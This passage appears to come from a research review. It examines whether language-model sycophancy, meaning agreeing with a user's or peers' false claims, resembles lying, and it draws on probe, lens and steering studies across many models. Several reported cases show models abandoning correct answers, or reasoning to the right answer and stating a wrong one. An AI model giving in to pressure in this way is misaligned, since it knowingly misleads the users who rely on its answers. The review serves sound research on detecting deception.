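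Retraining the probe can also mislead. On one version of the game with Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on that version scored 0.080 on the rival conversations, while a probe trained on another version scored 0.986 on the same conversations. Both probes scored perfectly on the ally conversations. A fair test should therefore use training data for which the competing explanations make different predictions, and apply one fixed probe to every condition.

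For sycophancy and lying, a researcher could build such a test from short conversations in which the user suggests an answer and the model replies either "Yes, that's right" or "No, that's not right". In the training conversations, the system prompt tells the model to lie about some topics and be honest about others, and the topics swap roles in half of the conversations. If the question is about Australia's capital and the topic calls for a lie, the model says yes to Sydney and no to Canberra. If the topic calls for honesty, it does the reverse. With equal numbers of each case, a probe can't identify the lies from the instruction, the topic, the word "yes" or whether the user is right, so it has to detect that the reply is false.

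The researcher would then apply this probe, unchanged, to conversations with no instruction to lie. In one group, the user says Australia's capital is Sydney and the model agrees, although it answers Canberra every time when asked plainly. In the other, the user says Canberra and the model agrees. The model's reply is the same in both groups. Guo and colleagues measured a 7.0% sycophancy rate on questions that Llama-3.3-70B answered unanimously, so collecting 100 sycophantic cases would take about 1,400 such questions. With 100 cases in each group, the standard error of the AUROC would be about 0.04 or less, small enough to distinguish 0.55 from 0.83.

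The test also needs lies that are neither instructed nor sycophantic, because detectors often miss uninstructed lies of any kind. For example, the model could play a car dealer and answer "Yes, that's right" when a buyer asks whether a crashed car is accident-free. If the probe detects both the dealer's lies and the sycophantic agreement, the same detector works for both. If it detects the dealer's lies but misses the sycophancy, while a probe trained on the sycophantic cases does well, giving in to a user differs from lying in that model. If it misses both, the lack of an instruction is the likelier cause, and the failure is weak evidence about sycophancy. Ranking the attention heads on the same conversations would show whether the components overlap when the model actually gives in.

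## Is the original answer still represented when the model gives in?

A probe reduces a model's activations to one score, so it can't show which answers the model represents. Researchers translate activations at intermediate layers into words to see whether the model still represents Canberra while agreeing that Australia's capital is Sydney. They have found traces of the abandoned answer in some models and hardly any in others, and the results depend heavily on what they try to read.

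### Reading the layers as words

A language model finishes by converting its last layer's activations into a score, called a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher the logit, the likelier the token comes next. The *logit lens*, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies this conversion to an earlier layer, as if the model stopped there:

scores = W_U · norm(h_ℓ).

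Here h_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, norm is the rescaling the model applies before its output, and W_U is the matrix that turns activations into logits. If "Canberra" ranks high at layer 20 and "Sydney" ranks high at the end, the layers in between changed the answer.

This assumes that middle layers store information in the same form as the last layer, which they needn't do. Suppose that activations have only two numbers. At layer 20 the model stores "Canberra" in the first number, and later layers copy it into the second, where the output conversion looks for it. The logit lens would find nothing at layer 20. The *Jacobian lens*, from a 2026 paper by Gurnee and colleagues, corrects for this:

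scores = W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ), with J_ℓ = E[∂h_L/∂h_ℓ].

The matrix J_ℓ records how much a small change in each number at layer ℓ changes each number at the last layer L, averaged over a large sample of ordinary text. In the example, J_ℓ would move the first number into the second, and "Canberra" would appear. Because J_ℓ is an average, the lens can miss information that a model handles in an unusual way.

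### Does the right answer form and then lose?

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, applied the logit lens to multiple-choice questions from MMLU. They put a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B" before each question, always naming a wrong option, and compared the layers with those for the plain question. At each layer they scored option x as

DS(x) = (l_x − l_min) / (l_max − l_min),

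where l_x is the option's logit and l_min and l_max are the lowest and highest of the four. If the logits are 6, 4, 3 and 2, the options score 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.

In the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B, neither the right answer nor the user's wrong one was clearly ahead in the first ten layers. Without the user's opinion in the prompt, the right answer pulled ahead from about layer 16. When the opinion was included, the user's answer pulled ahead instead and dominated from about layer 19. Replacing activations at the critical layers reduced sycophancy, so the shift helps cause the final answer.

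In the readings taken with the opinion present, the right answer never gained a strong lead at any layer, although the paper's title suggests that the model settles on that answer and then drops it. Wang and colleagues conclude that the opinion keeps a preference for the right answer from emerging. These results are weak evidence that the answer survives, and they fit belief revision at least as well. They may also mix different kinds of questions. Across seven models, the average rate of agreement with the wrong opinion was 63.7%, but this includes questions that a model would have got wrong anyway, where it had no right answer to abandon.

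Halawi and colleagues found that when a prompt contains examples with false labels, middle layers compute the correct label and late layers replace it with the false one. Pandey looked for this pattern in three models by running the logit lens on trivia questions. Pandey split the prompts in which the user was wrong into those where the model agreed and those where it corrected the user. At each layer, Pandey measured the gap between the two groups in the log-odds of one answer over its opposite.

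| Model | Largest gap | Layer of the largest gap | Gap at the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 20.1 | 19 of 26 | 8.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 6.6 | 30 of 32 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.9 | 80 of 80 | 1.9 |

Pandey takes a gap that peaks and then shrinks as a sign that the model works out the right answer and overrides it later. That inference depends on which answer positive log-odds favour, and Pandey's definition is ambiguous. If they always favour correcting the user, the two groups would look alike in the middle layers if the model still represented the right answer there, and the gap would open late. Llama fits that pattern better than Gemma does. If they favour whatever answer the model finally gives, still representing the right answer would push the sycophantic group below zero in the middle layers, and the gap would peak there, as it does in Gemma.

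A gap between two groups of prompts doesn't show that the right answer was ahead in any conversation where the model gave in. Mistral's peak also comes only two layers before the end, which leaves few layers for a separate override.

### Right reasoning, wrong answer

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives researchers a record they can read without a lens. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, asked models a question and then pushed back eight times without new evidence, using doubt, appeals to experts or consensus, and suggested wrong answers. A judge model read each piece of reasoning, without seeing the question or the right answer, and reported which answer the reasoning reached.

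In one case, the question was where tonsillar tissue is commonly found, and the right answer was C. The user asked only "Are you sure?" Qwen3-32B worked through the options again and concluded that the answer was C, but then told the user it was D.

Li and colleagues looked at the first moment when a model that had been right gave a wrong answer. With Qwen3-32B's thinking mode on, the reasoning still reached the right answer in about half of these cases, and with thinking off in 13% to 15%. They conclude that reasoning creates the gap between what the model works out and what it says. Converting their percentages into counts gives a different picture:

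| Questions | Thinking | First wrong answers | Reasoning still right | Reasoning wrong or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | On | 67 | 34 | 33 |
| General knowledge | Off | 179 | 23 | 156 |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU | On | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| MMLU-Pro | Off | 82 | 12 | 70 |

The main effect of thinking was to remove most of the cases in which both the reasoning and the answer were wrong. It also added a few cases in which the reasoning was right but the answer was wrong. Some of the difference comes from the set-up, because with thinking off the model has no separate reasoning for its answer to contradict.

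The researchers then checked which token Qwen3-32B was most likely to produce immediately after its reasoning. In 84% of the cases where right reasoning came before a wrong answer, that token was the right letter, with an average probability of 0.82. So in these cases the model still favored the right answer when its reply began. If the model sampled its words randomly, some of the wrong letters could be due to chance, since a probability of 0.82 leaves a nearly one in five chance of another letter. But Li and colleagues found that the mismatches were concentrated in rounds where the user named a wrong option, which chance alone wouldn't produce.

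The samples from other models were smaller. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that also reasons separately, still included the right answer in its reasoning in 12 of 14 general-knowledge cases and 9 of 17 MMLU-Pro cases.

In another study, models that gave in usually did so in their reasoning as well as their answers. Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026), in *Talked Out of the Truth*, tested five models that reason about images, including GPT-5.4-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on tasks such as reading clocks and solving geometry problems. They kept only questions that a model had answered correctly, then asserted a wrong answer. When the wrong answer came in the same message as the question, the models gave in at almost the same rate in their reasoning as in their answers. The average rates were 17.9% for reasoning and 17.0% for answers in Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, and 61.4% and 59.6% in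 Mistral-Small-4.

Islam and colleagues also replaced the reasoning that a model wrote under pressure with the reasoning it had written without pressure. On math problems with figures, this corrected 79.2% of the sycophantic answers, so the answers mostly followed the reasoning. The remaining fifth resemble the tonsil case, because the model was given correct reasoning and still answered wrongly.

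Written reasoning doesn't directly show a model's activations, and a model can write a justification for an answer it reached some other way. But the two studies suggest that a model can give in at different stages, either in its argument or only in its final answer.

### A premise that nobody states

In *Silent Dissent*, published in October, Ni and Zou (2026) first tried to read an abandoned answer directly, as Wang and colleagues had. To test the method on a case where they knew what to expect, they had a coordinator tell a model which letter to report, regardless of its own answer, and looked for the model's own letter at a layer chosen in advance. That letter ranked first in 0 of 1,000 cases. Failing to find the right letter is therefore poor evidence that the model has lost the answer, which weakens the case for revision that rests on readings of multiple-choice letters.

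Ni and Zou then looked for an intermediate step that the model needs to reach its answer. To complete "The capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located is", a model has to get from the church to Spain and from Spain to Madrid. They call Spain the *bridge*. The conversation never mentions Spain, so if it appears in the activations, the model must have worked it out.

The pressure came from other AI agents, not from a user. The model first completed the statement alone. Three scripted agents then all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome, which belongs to a different fact whose bridge is Italy. This setup copies Solomon Asch's psychology experiments, in which actors all gave the same wrong answer to see whether a volunteer would follow. A moderator then asked the model to complete the statement again, and the researchers read the residual stream at the last token before its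 answer.

The experiment used only two-step facts that a model could complete both in full and at each step. These made up 3% to 9% of a collection of 45,595. Of these, only the facts the model also got right when answering alone went on to the round with peers.

For each agent that gave in, the researchers checked whether the bridge was among the 100 highest-ranked tokens, out of 128,000 or more. They subtracted the rate for an unrelated bridge, such as a country that appeared nowhere in the conversation, and averaged over a range of layers. A reading of 0.85 therefore means that Spain's rate of appearing in the top 100 was 85 percentage points higher than an unrelated country's.

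| Model | Agents that gave in | Jacobian lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 0.00 |

In three of the four models, a good share of the agents that stated the majority's answer still represented the bridge to their own answer, but in Llama hardly any did.

Ni and Zou registered their layers, categories of fact and statistical tests for each model before running it on the test facts, so they could not pick the layers with the best results afterwards. However, their rules changed between models. For Qwen3.6-27B, the original rule selected only layer 62 of 64, where both lenses read the bridge equally well. They then wrote a new rule that favoured layers where the Jacobian lens had done better on separate development facts, and used it for Llama too. The comparison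 between lenses is cleanest for Gemma, where the rule did not use the logit lens. Ni and Zou had predicted no difference there, but found 0.24 against 0.05.

The reading also depends on the threshold of 100. With a threshold of 10, it fell to 0.12 for Qwen3.5-4B and 0.00 for the others. With a threshold of 500, it rose to 0.21 for Llama and 0.56 for Gemma. The bridge is therefore present, but it is usually far from being the model's next word.

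Finding the bridge in a model's activations also doesn't show that the original answer is still there, because reading "the country where the Sagrada Familia is located" may be enough to bring up Spain, whatever the model goes on to conclude about the capital. Ni and Zou tested whether the bridge was still usable by adding its direction to the activations of agents that had given in. At the best strength, this made the original answer the most likely next word for 41% of the Qwen3.5-4B agents and 19% of the Qwen3.6-27B agents, compared with 8% and 9% for an unrelated bridge. Adding the bridge's direction had no effect in Gemma or Llama, although adding the direction of the original answer itself worked in all four models. Ni and Zou chose the best strength after seeing the results, so the effect sizes are probably overestimated.

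### Hiding the earlier answer

An agent that gives in can still see its earlier answer in the conversation. If that answer was "Madrid", the agent may recover Spain from it, and detecting Spain in the model's internal state would then show only that the model can look back at the conversation. To check this, Ni and Zou replaced the earlier answer with "(answer submitted)" and ran the round again.

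| Model | Gave in, answer visible | Gave in, answer hidden | Reading, answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | 0.25 |

The bridge appeared in all four models, so the agents could work it out from the question alone while stating the majority's answer. It also appeared when an agent had not answered before its peers spoke. Llama's near-zero reading seems to depend on the set-up, since it rose to 0.25 when the earlier answer was hidden and was 0.20 in 29 agents that gave in during an unscripted debate between copies of the model.

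Seeing its own answer greatly changed how often Qwen3.5-4B gave in. This matters for sycophancy tests because in some the user gives an opinion with the question, before the model has answered, and in others the user pushes back after it has answered.

A smaller check on the development facts provides the most useful result for the comparison with lying. A coordinator told every agent what to state regardless of what it believed, and nearly all complied. The bridge reading was 0.25 for Qwen3.5-4B, 0.04 for Qwen3.6-27B, 0.01 for Gemma and 0.00 for Llama. In three models, the premise was easier to find in agents that gave in to peers than in agents that stated a falsehood under orders. Ni and Zou's explanation is that a model told what to say does not need to work out its own answer. If so, an instruction that supplies the lie, like the one in Pandey's prompts, may leave little trace of the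 truth when the model answers.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to users. Three agreeing peers are stronger evidence than one user, and a single peer swayed an agent at most 10% of the time. Only Llama's prompt put the peers' statements in the user's turn. Ni and Zou cite two 2026 studies that are closer to the user case. Davide and Collova found that a model which goes along with a false assumption in a question still represents the true entity. Kawada and Kellis found that models adopt answers from outside sources, including users, even after rejecting those answers when asked to check them.

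### Do truth readings change during a conversation?

The belief revision reading predicts that what a model represents as true should change when the user speaks. Tran (2026) tested this in *Not One Belief* by training a truth probe on a model's first answers. The probe was a logistic regression that predicted whether an answer was correct from the last layer's activations, averaged over the words of the answer. Tran then applied the probe, without retraining, to the model's second answer, after the user had asked again, agreed, or suggested a right or wrong answer.

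Qwen2.5-7B answered 81 of 200 trivia questions wrongly and gave a wrong answer again when the user simply asked it to repeat itself. The probe's score, which runs from 0 to 1, rose by 0.38 on those 81 wrong answers. If the probe measured truth, its score should not have changed. Tran concludes that in this model the probe tracks the answer the model keeps, whether or not it is true.

When Tran tested the probe on questions it hadn't trained on, the rise held up in only two of six models, Qwen2.5-7B (0.32) and Llama-3-8B (0.20). It didn't hold up in Qwen2-7B, and the score fell in Qwen2.5-14B, Mistral-7B and Phi-4. The probe could still tell right first answers from wrong ones in every model, so the failure arises after the user replies.

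Repeating an old mistake is not sycophancy, so the relevant cases are the 119 questions that Qwen2.5-7B first got right. When the user said its answer was wrong and suggested a false one, the model gave a wrong answer on 30 of them. When the user stated the false answer without criticizing the model's, it gave a wrong answer on 77. Tran therefore argues that the supplied answer influences the model far more than the user's disapproval does.

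On the 30 questions, the frozen probe's score fell by 0.35. This could happen whether the probe tracked truth or commitment to an answer, since the model had abandoned its first one. For a more informative measure, Tran had the model judge whether the answer it had given was true and recorded the probability it put on "true". That probability dropped by an average of 0.845 on the same questions. It can't have started above 1, so after giving in the model put at most about a 16% chance, on average, on its new answer being true.

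This looks much more like the original answer surviving than like the model revising it. Across all the questions, the model's own judgments also separated right answers from wrong ones as well after the persuasion as before, with an AUROC of 0.85 before and 0.86 after, while the frozen probe's AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.65. The judgments are stronger evidence if the model made them with the user's message still in context. If it made them in a fresh conversation, they show only that it hadn't permanently lost the fact. This part of the evidence comes from one small model and one set of trivia questions.

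*Language Models Encode the Contextual Truth of Propositions* (Sarkar, Ramu and Rudinger, 2026), which Tran cites, provides better evidence that representations of truth can move. It found that when two models worked together on a task through dialogue, one model's assertion could shift the other's linear representation of whether a statement was true. In a joint task, a partner may well know something the model doesn't, so a shift can be the correct response. Whether the same shift happens for a fact the model already knows, such as Australia's capital, is a separate question.

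This kind of shift is also not specific to persuasion. Ying and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Long and colleagues in which truth probes followed the answer that a deceptive instruction called for instead of the true one. If a probe's reading flips both when a model accepts a partner's claim and when it follows an instruction to deceive, the flip alone isn't enough to show that the model was persuaded.

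### Confidence and giving in

Models give in less often when they were confident in their first answer. Ying and colleagues found this in Llama-3.3-70B whether the first answer was right or wrong. At similar confidence, the model also gave in less often when its first answer was right. They suggest that the model may have some implicit awareness of its own correctness that its stated probabilities don't fully capture. Guo and colleagues measured a much larger gap between unanimous and divided samples, which is consistent with this.

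Belief revision predicts this pattern. Suppose a user's disagreement divides the model's odds on its original answer by 4, whatever the question. If the model gave Canberra a 60% chance and the user says Sydney, its odds on Canberra fall from 1.5 to 0.375, or 27%, and it switches. If it gave Canberra a 99% chance, its odds fall from 99 to about 25, or 96%, and it keeps its answer.

Confidence could have the same effect if the model were knowingly saying something false. If training has taught a model to agree unless the user's claim is too implausible, it will agree with near misses and reject blatant errors without changing its estimate of how likely either is to be true. So the effect of confidence can't show whether a model that gives in has changed its estimate or is knowingly saying something false.

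If models give in because they treat the user's opinion as evidence, they should give in more often to experts. Wang and colleagues had users introduce themselves as beginners, intermediates or experts, such as a professor of computer science. Agreement with the user changed by at most 4.4 percentage points in any of the seven models. Models gave in less when the prompt said "They believe" instead of "I believe", although the claim was the same. These results are hard to explain as careful updating of beliefs. Models may still revise their beliefs in a cruder way, where any mention of an answer makes it seem more likely.

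Both processes may well occur, on different questions. Wang and colleagues included many questions that the models couldn't reliably answer, and in their study the right answer never formed. Ni and Zou used only facts that the models had shown they knew, and the premise often survived. But the choice of questions doesn't fully explain the difference, because Islam and colleagues also kept only questions that the models had answered correctly, and the reasoning still gave way.

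Uncertainty doesn't explain every case of giving in either. In Qwen3.5-4B agents, the reading for the bridge before the peers spoke was 0.22 higher on questions where the agents later joined the majority than on questions where they kept their answer. If agents gave in only when they were uncertain, it should have been lower. This result is exploratory and comes from 54 agents, and a readable bridge isn't the same as a confident answer.

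A more direct test would be to sort the questions by the model's confidence before examining its layers. Researchers could sample each answer many times, as Guo and colleagues did, and then look for the bridge in the cases where the model gave in to a user. If the bridge is weak where the samples were split and strong where they were unanimous, the model revises its view on some questions and overrides it on others. If the bridge is equally strong in both, confidence affects how easily the model gives in but not how much of its own answer remains.

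## Does sycophancy have a signature of its own, or several?

To compare sycophancy with lying, researchers first need to know which part of a model's activations corresponds to sycophancy. They can take the average activations for replies that give in to a mistaken user and subtract the average for replies that correct the user. But much of the resulting direction may reflect agreement in general, because replies that give in tend to begin with "yes" and corrections with "no".

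The "yes" in sycophantic replies could make sycophancy look like lying or unlike it, depending on the lies. If the lies take the form "Yes, it's Sydney", they share this "yes", and the directions for sycophancy and lying will point the same way even if the model handles the two quite differently. If the lies take the form "No, it isn't Canberra", the directions will tend to point opposite ways, again for reasons unrelated to honesty. Comparing sycophantic replies with honest agreement removes this problem, because both contain "yes".

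### Agreement, honest agreement and praise

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, built this control into their data. A user claims that 18 − 12 is 5, or that it is 6, and asks what the model believes. The reply gives one answer or the other, which makes four cases:

| | Reply is true | Reply is false |
|---|---|---|
| Reply agrees with the user | Genuine agreement | Sycophantic agreement |
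| Reply disagrees with the user | Correct disagreement | Incorrect disagreement |

The researchers used arithmetic problems and eight sets of simple facts adapted from Marks and Tegmark. They kept a question only if the model, when asked neutrally, gave the right answer in at least 80% of 50 samples and clearly preferred it to the next most likely one. They added praise to some replies, such as "That was such an insightful question". The user is introduced as, for example, a mathematics professor at Caltech, so praise for a question about 18 − 12 is plainly excessive.

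To find a direction for each behaviour, Vennemeyer and colleagues averaged the activations at the end of the replies that showed it and subtracted the average for all the other replies. In Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical in layers 2 to 10, with a cosine of about 0.99. By layer 25 the cosine had dropped to about 0.07, and from layer 30 the directions partly realigned. Between layers 20 and 30, the directions separated the two kinds of agreement with an AUROC above 0.97. The praise direction was nearly perpendicular to both throughout, with cosines below 0.2. The pattern was similar in four other models, including Llama-3.3-70B.

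So the early layers seem to represent only that the reply agrees, and later layers also represent whether the agreement is honest. But this doesn't require a signal specific to sycophancy. Suppose that activations have only two numbers. The first is 1 if the reply agrees with the user and −1 if it disagrees. The second is s if the reply is true and −s if it is false. Sycophantic agreement is then at (1, −s) and genuine agreement at (1, s). If the four cases are equally common, subtracting the average of the other three from each gives directions proportional to (1, −s) and (1, s), whose cosine is

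(1 − s²) / (1 + s²).

The cosine is 0.99 at s = 0.07, when the model barely represents whether the reply is true, and 0.07 at s = 0.93. Two ordinary signals, one for agreement and one for truth, would therefore produce the geometry seen in Qwen3-30B.

Another of the researchers' results fits this account. In Llama-3.3-70B, at layer 30, the directions worked best at the end of the reply, with AUROCs of 0.97 on arithmetic and 1.00 on general claims. Two tokens earlier, the AUROCs were only 0.68 and 0.56. The arithmetic replies give the answer at the very end, so we would expect this pattern if the directions depend on a false answer that has just appeared in the text.

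If sycophantic agreement is agreement plus falsehood, it shares the falsehood with a lie. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave its relation to honesty and deception open. Their result need not conflict with the failure of truth probes on sycophantic answers, because those answers were letters such as (D), whereas the replies in their study contain complete false statements. The model agreed with almost no false claims by itself, so the researchers must have inserted the sycophantic replies. The directions therefore show how the model represents a sycophantic reply already in the conversation, which may differ from how it arrives at one.

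### Can each behaviour be steered separately?

Vennemeyer and colleagues tested whether steering with each direction changed only the corresponding behaviour. Averaged over layers, the sycophantic direction changed sycophantic agreement by 16.6 percentage points in Qwen3-30B, and neither of the other behaviours by more than about 1 point. It changed sycophantic agreement by 10.4 points in Qwen3-4B and 7.1 in Llama-3.1-8B, and the other behaviours by at most 1.5 and 0.6 points respectively. The praise direction was less selective in the Llama model, where it changed praise by 38.8 points and another behaviour by 7.9.

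This is weaker evidence than it seems that the two kinds of agreement are independent. Before steering, the models agreed with every correct claim and almost no false ones. The researchers then steered sycophantic agreement up and genuine agreement down. A single control for agreement would have had the same effects, because turning it up could not raise genuine agreement any further and turning it down could hardly lower sycophantic agreement.

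A harder test avoids this problem. On questions based on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, Qwen3-30B often agreed with false claims before any steering, so both rates had room to rise or fall. The table gives the share of all 2,451 answers that agreed with a false claim and the share that agreed with a true one.

| Steering | Agreed with a false claim | Agreed with a true claim |
|---|---|---|
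| None | 49.8% | 6.2% |
| Towards sycophantic agreement | 52.7% | 6.3% |
| Away from sycophantic agreement | 45.3% | 6.0% |
| Towards genuine agreement | 50.7% | 9.1% |
| Away from genuine agreement | 49.6% | 5.3% |

Each direction mostly changed its own kind of agreement. A single control wouldn't produce that pattern, but an agreement signal combined with a truth signal might. Steering along (1, −s) pushes towards agreement and towards a false reply, so both pushes favour repeating the user's claim when it is wrong and oppose each other when it is right. The effects were small, even though the researchers steered eight times as strongly as in the main experiments. They also didn't check that the model knew the answers, so some of the 49.8% is probably due to ignorance.

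### Steering towards truth or away from giving in

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, compared a sycophancy direction with a truth direction, studying answers that change from right to wrong under pressure. The model answers a TruthfulQA question, the user says something like "I don't think that's right, are you sure?", and the model answers again. Gemma-3-4B abandoned 40.7% of its right answers, and Llama-3.2-3B abandoned 51.7%.

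The researchers trained a probe on each attention head and steered the heads whose probes were most accurate. This cut the rate to 34.4% in Gemma and 25.0% in Llama. Adding random directions to the heads also reduced the Llama rate, to 42.7%, so part of the drop in Llama comes from disturbing the model in any direction. On two other sets of questions, the same steering reduced the rate by 0.9 to 7.6 points.

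Genadi and colleagues took their truth direction from inference-time intervention, an earlier method that steers attention heads towards true answers. In Gemma, steering towards truth made both first and second answers more accurate, but the model switched away from correct answers just as often. Steering against sycophancy made it switch away from fewer correct answers, with little effect on the accuracy of first answers. So making a model more accurate and making it keep its correct answers seem to be different interventions.

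One direction points towards true answers and the other towards abandoning them. They had an average cosine of −0.22 across heads, with a spread of 0.12, and shared about a third of their top 32 heads. Genadi and colleagues conclude that the mechanisms are related but largely separate. A negative cosine would be expected if giving in were related to falsehood, but −0.22 is far from −1, and an ordinary cosine is an unreliable guide to whether two probes agree.

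The heads with the most accurate sycophancy probes attended mainly to the end of the conversation, where the user objects and the model apologises, while heads with inaccurate probes spread their attention more evenly. This suggests that the sycophancy direction responds partly to the user challenging the model, which doesn't happen when the user asks a single factual question.

Pandey attributes the small overlap to differences in prompt format, and says the study of twelve models avoided them by using identical templates for sycophancy and falsehood. But Pandey's prompts for the two also differ. Prompt format may still explain some of the gap, since one direction comes from single questions and the other from conversations that include an objection.

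### Facts and matters of taste

"Pineapple belongs on pizza" is neither true nor false, so a model that agrees with it to please a user hasn't stated a falsehood for a truth probe to detect. At most, the model is being insincere by claiming to share a view it doesn't hold. To establish that, researchers would have to show that it holds a different view.

*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) tests for sycophancy by presenting each topic twice, with the user taking opposite sides. Llama-3-8B, told to answer like a friend in a casual conversation, agreed 90% of the time that books are better than movies. It usually disagreed when the user preferred movies, so it seems to have a stable preference for books. On seven other topics, it agreed with both sides, 93% of the time on average. One of these topics concerned sugar, and the rest were matters of taste, such as cats against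 dogs. Asked neutrally, it agreed with a side only 5% of the time. The model had no settled view on these topics to misreport, which fits indifference to truth better than lying.

If agreeing about opinions can't involve a falsehood signal, then a direction that works equally well for opinions and facts probably isn't tracking falsehood. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* compares the two. In the factual conversations, the model first corrects a false claim, and in the opinion conversations it first takes a neutral position. The user then pushes back, and the model either gives in or doesn't. The researchers collected 500 replies of each kind per model and trained probes on the activations at the end of the conversation.

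| Training data | Test data | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Factual | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Factual | Opinion | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinion | Opinion | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Opinion | Factual | 0.87 | 0.70 |

In Gemma, the steering directions for opinion sycophancy and factual sycophancy had a cosine similarity of 0.84, and steering with either direction changed both kinds by 63 to 82 percentage points. In Llama, the cosine similarity was −0.11. The opinion direction changed opinion sycophancy by 59 points but factual sycophancy by only 11, and the factual direction changed factual sycophancy by 22 points and opinion sycophancy by 19.

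The signal shared by both kinds in Gemma is therefore more likely to be about abandoning a position than about saying something false. Factual sycophancy has a more distinct signature in Llama, which could include a falsehood signal, but the results don't establish one. Neither data set includes a user who is right, so the probes could also be detecting agreement, or stock phrases that a model uses when it backs down. If a model backs down the same way on every topic, that alone would make its sycophancy look unified.

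Pandey's result on opinions supports the same distinction. Sycophancy about facts, false statements and opinions share some of their top attention heads, from 4 of 15 in Gemma-2-2B to 29 of 72 in Llama-3.3-70B. But the opinion direction is almost perpendicular to the factual one (cosine below 0.14), as expected if the opinion prompts contain no error to detect.

The shared heads also have no consistent effect on agreement with opinions. When Pandey zeroed them, Llama-3.3-70B's rate of agreement fell 6.5 points from 27%, while Gemma-2-2B shifted slightly towards agreement. Llama-3.1-70B showed no clear change, and Qwen3-8B agreed with every opinion before and after. These models may simply use the heads to judge or answer almost any claim by a user.

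### A direction that disappeared

Some sycophancy directions may not exist. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, looked for one in Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B. The models answered trivia questions, and the user then objected with simple doubt, a claim of expertise, an emotional appeal or a report that everyone else disagreed. The models replaced right answers with wrong ones 41.8% and 43.1% of the time.

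The researchers looked for a direction at the last token before the second answer that would separate cases where the model gave in from cases where it didn't. In a pilot with 52 Qwen cases, they seemed to find one, with an AUROC of 0.81, but they had tested it on the same cases they used to find it. With 1,536 activations per case and so few cases, a direction found by subtracting one group's average from the other's will separate almost any two groups, even random ones. When they held out whole questions for testing, the AUROC dropped to 0.53.

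With all the data, the best scores were 0.582 for Qwen and 0.548 for Llama. The thresholds for beating chance, calculated by shuffling the labels, were 0.574 and 0.581, so Qwen barely beat chance and Llama didn't. Both scores were far below 0.70, the minimum Aamir and Bin Adil had set in advance for a usable direction. The same method reached an AUROC of 1.00 in both models when detecting whether the user had objected, so it can find a strong signal.

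Genadi and colleagues, by contrast, reported 99.6% accuracy for a probe on Gemma's residual stream. Much of the difference may be because their labelled examples include the second answer, in which a model that gives in often apologises. Luikham's probe for uninstructed deception also did far better on the reply than on the last token of the prompt. Probes may be able to detect much of what distinguishes giving in only once the model has started to do it.

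The null result also helps interpret Pandey's probe, which reads the same position but can succeed just by detecting that the user is wrong. In Aamir and Bin Adil's data, the user always objects to a right answer, so detecting the mistake doesn't help predict whether the model will give in. Their result is weak evidence about larger models, attention heads or signals that don't lie along a single direction. They did not test whether the direction plays a causal role, because they had planned to do so only if it reached 0.70.

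### Directions that capture something else

Without a control for honest agreement, Buchan's steering direction reduced agreement with correct statements as well as sycophantic agreement. The direction was the average activation for disagreement minus the average for agreement, taken at layer 8 of Llama-3-8B. Adding it cut agreement on the sycophantic topics by 89% and agreement with correct statements, such as that the Earth is round, by 14% from a similar starting point. When the prompt was neutral instead of casual, weaker steering reduced agreement with correct statements from 100% to 70%. A test that used only false claims would have missed this, because the model rarely agreed with false claims about settled facts even without steering.

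Buchan also found that sycophantic and factual agreement occupy different regions of activation space. The similarity between the two regions was 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.32 for random splits of the same data. But the steering direction overlapped with both regions about equally, so it couldn't target only one. The separation between the regions is weak evidence for a sycophancy signature, because the sycophantic agreements were mostly about things like cats and coffee and the factual ones about science. Random splits mix these topics, so subject matter alone could explain why their similarity was higher.

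Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) divide sycophancy by motive instead of topic in *Gotta Catch them all*. They gave Gemma-2-9B 948 situations involving social pressure and had it play characters who agree out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. A judge model that read only the replies identified the correct condition out of five 57.8% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Probes on the activations separated the characters perfectly from layer 14 onwards.

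Since each character has its own system prompt, the probes may have detected the description of the character. Jain and colleagues therefore also tested situations that had no character and differed in the type of pressure, and the probes still reached 96.7% at layer 18. But those situations also differ in wording, and the researchers acknowledge that the separation may reflect regularities in the text instead of anything like a motive.

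The three modes share a dominant direction and most of their attention heads, and differ mainly in directions along which the activations vary less. What they share is more useful for a comparison with lying. But the shared direction could reflect sycophancy in general or just playing an agreeable character on instruction, and the design doesn't require the agreeable replies to be false.

### Which kind could resemble lying?

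The best candidate for sycophancy that is also lying is agreement with a false factual claim by a model that reliably gives the right answer when asked neutrally. When a model agrees about a matter of taste, there is no falsehood for it to represent. Praise could be insincere, but the direction for praise inside the model is almost unrelated to the directions for agreement, and Vennemeyer and colleagues point out that praise has no objective standard of truth. A researcher would have to find out how the model assesses the user's work before calling its praise a lie.

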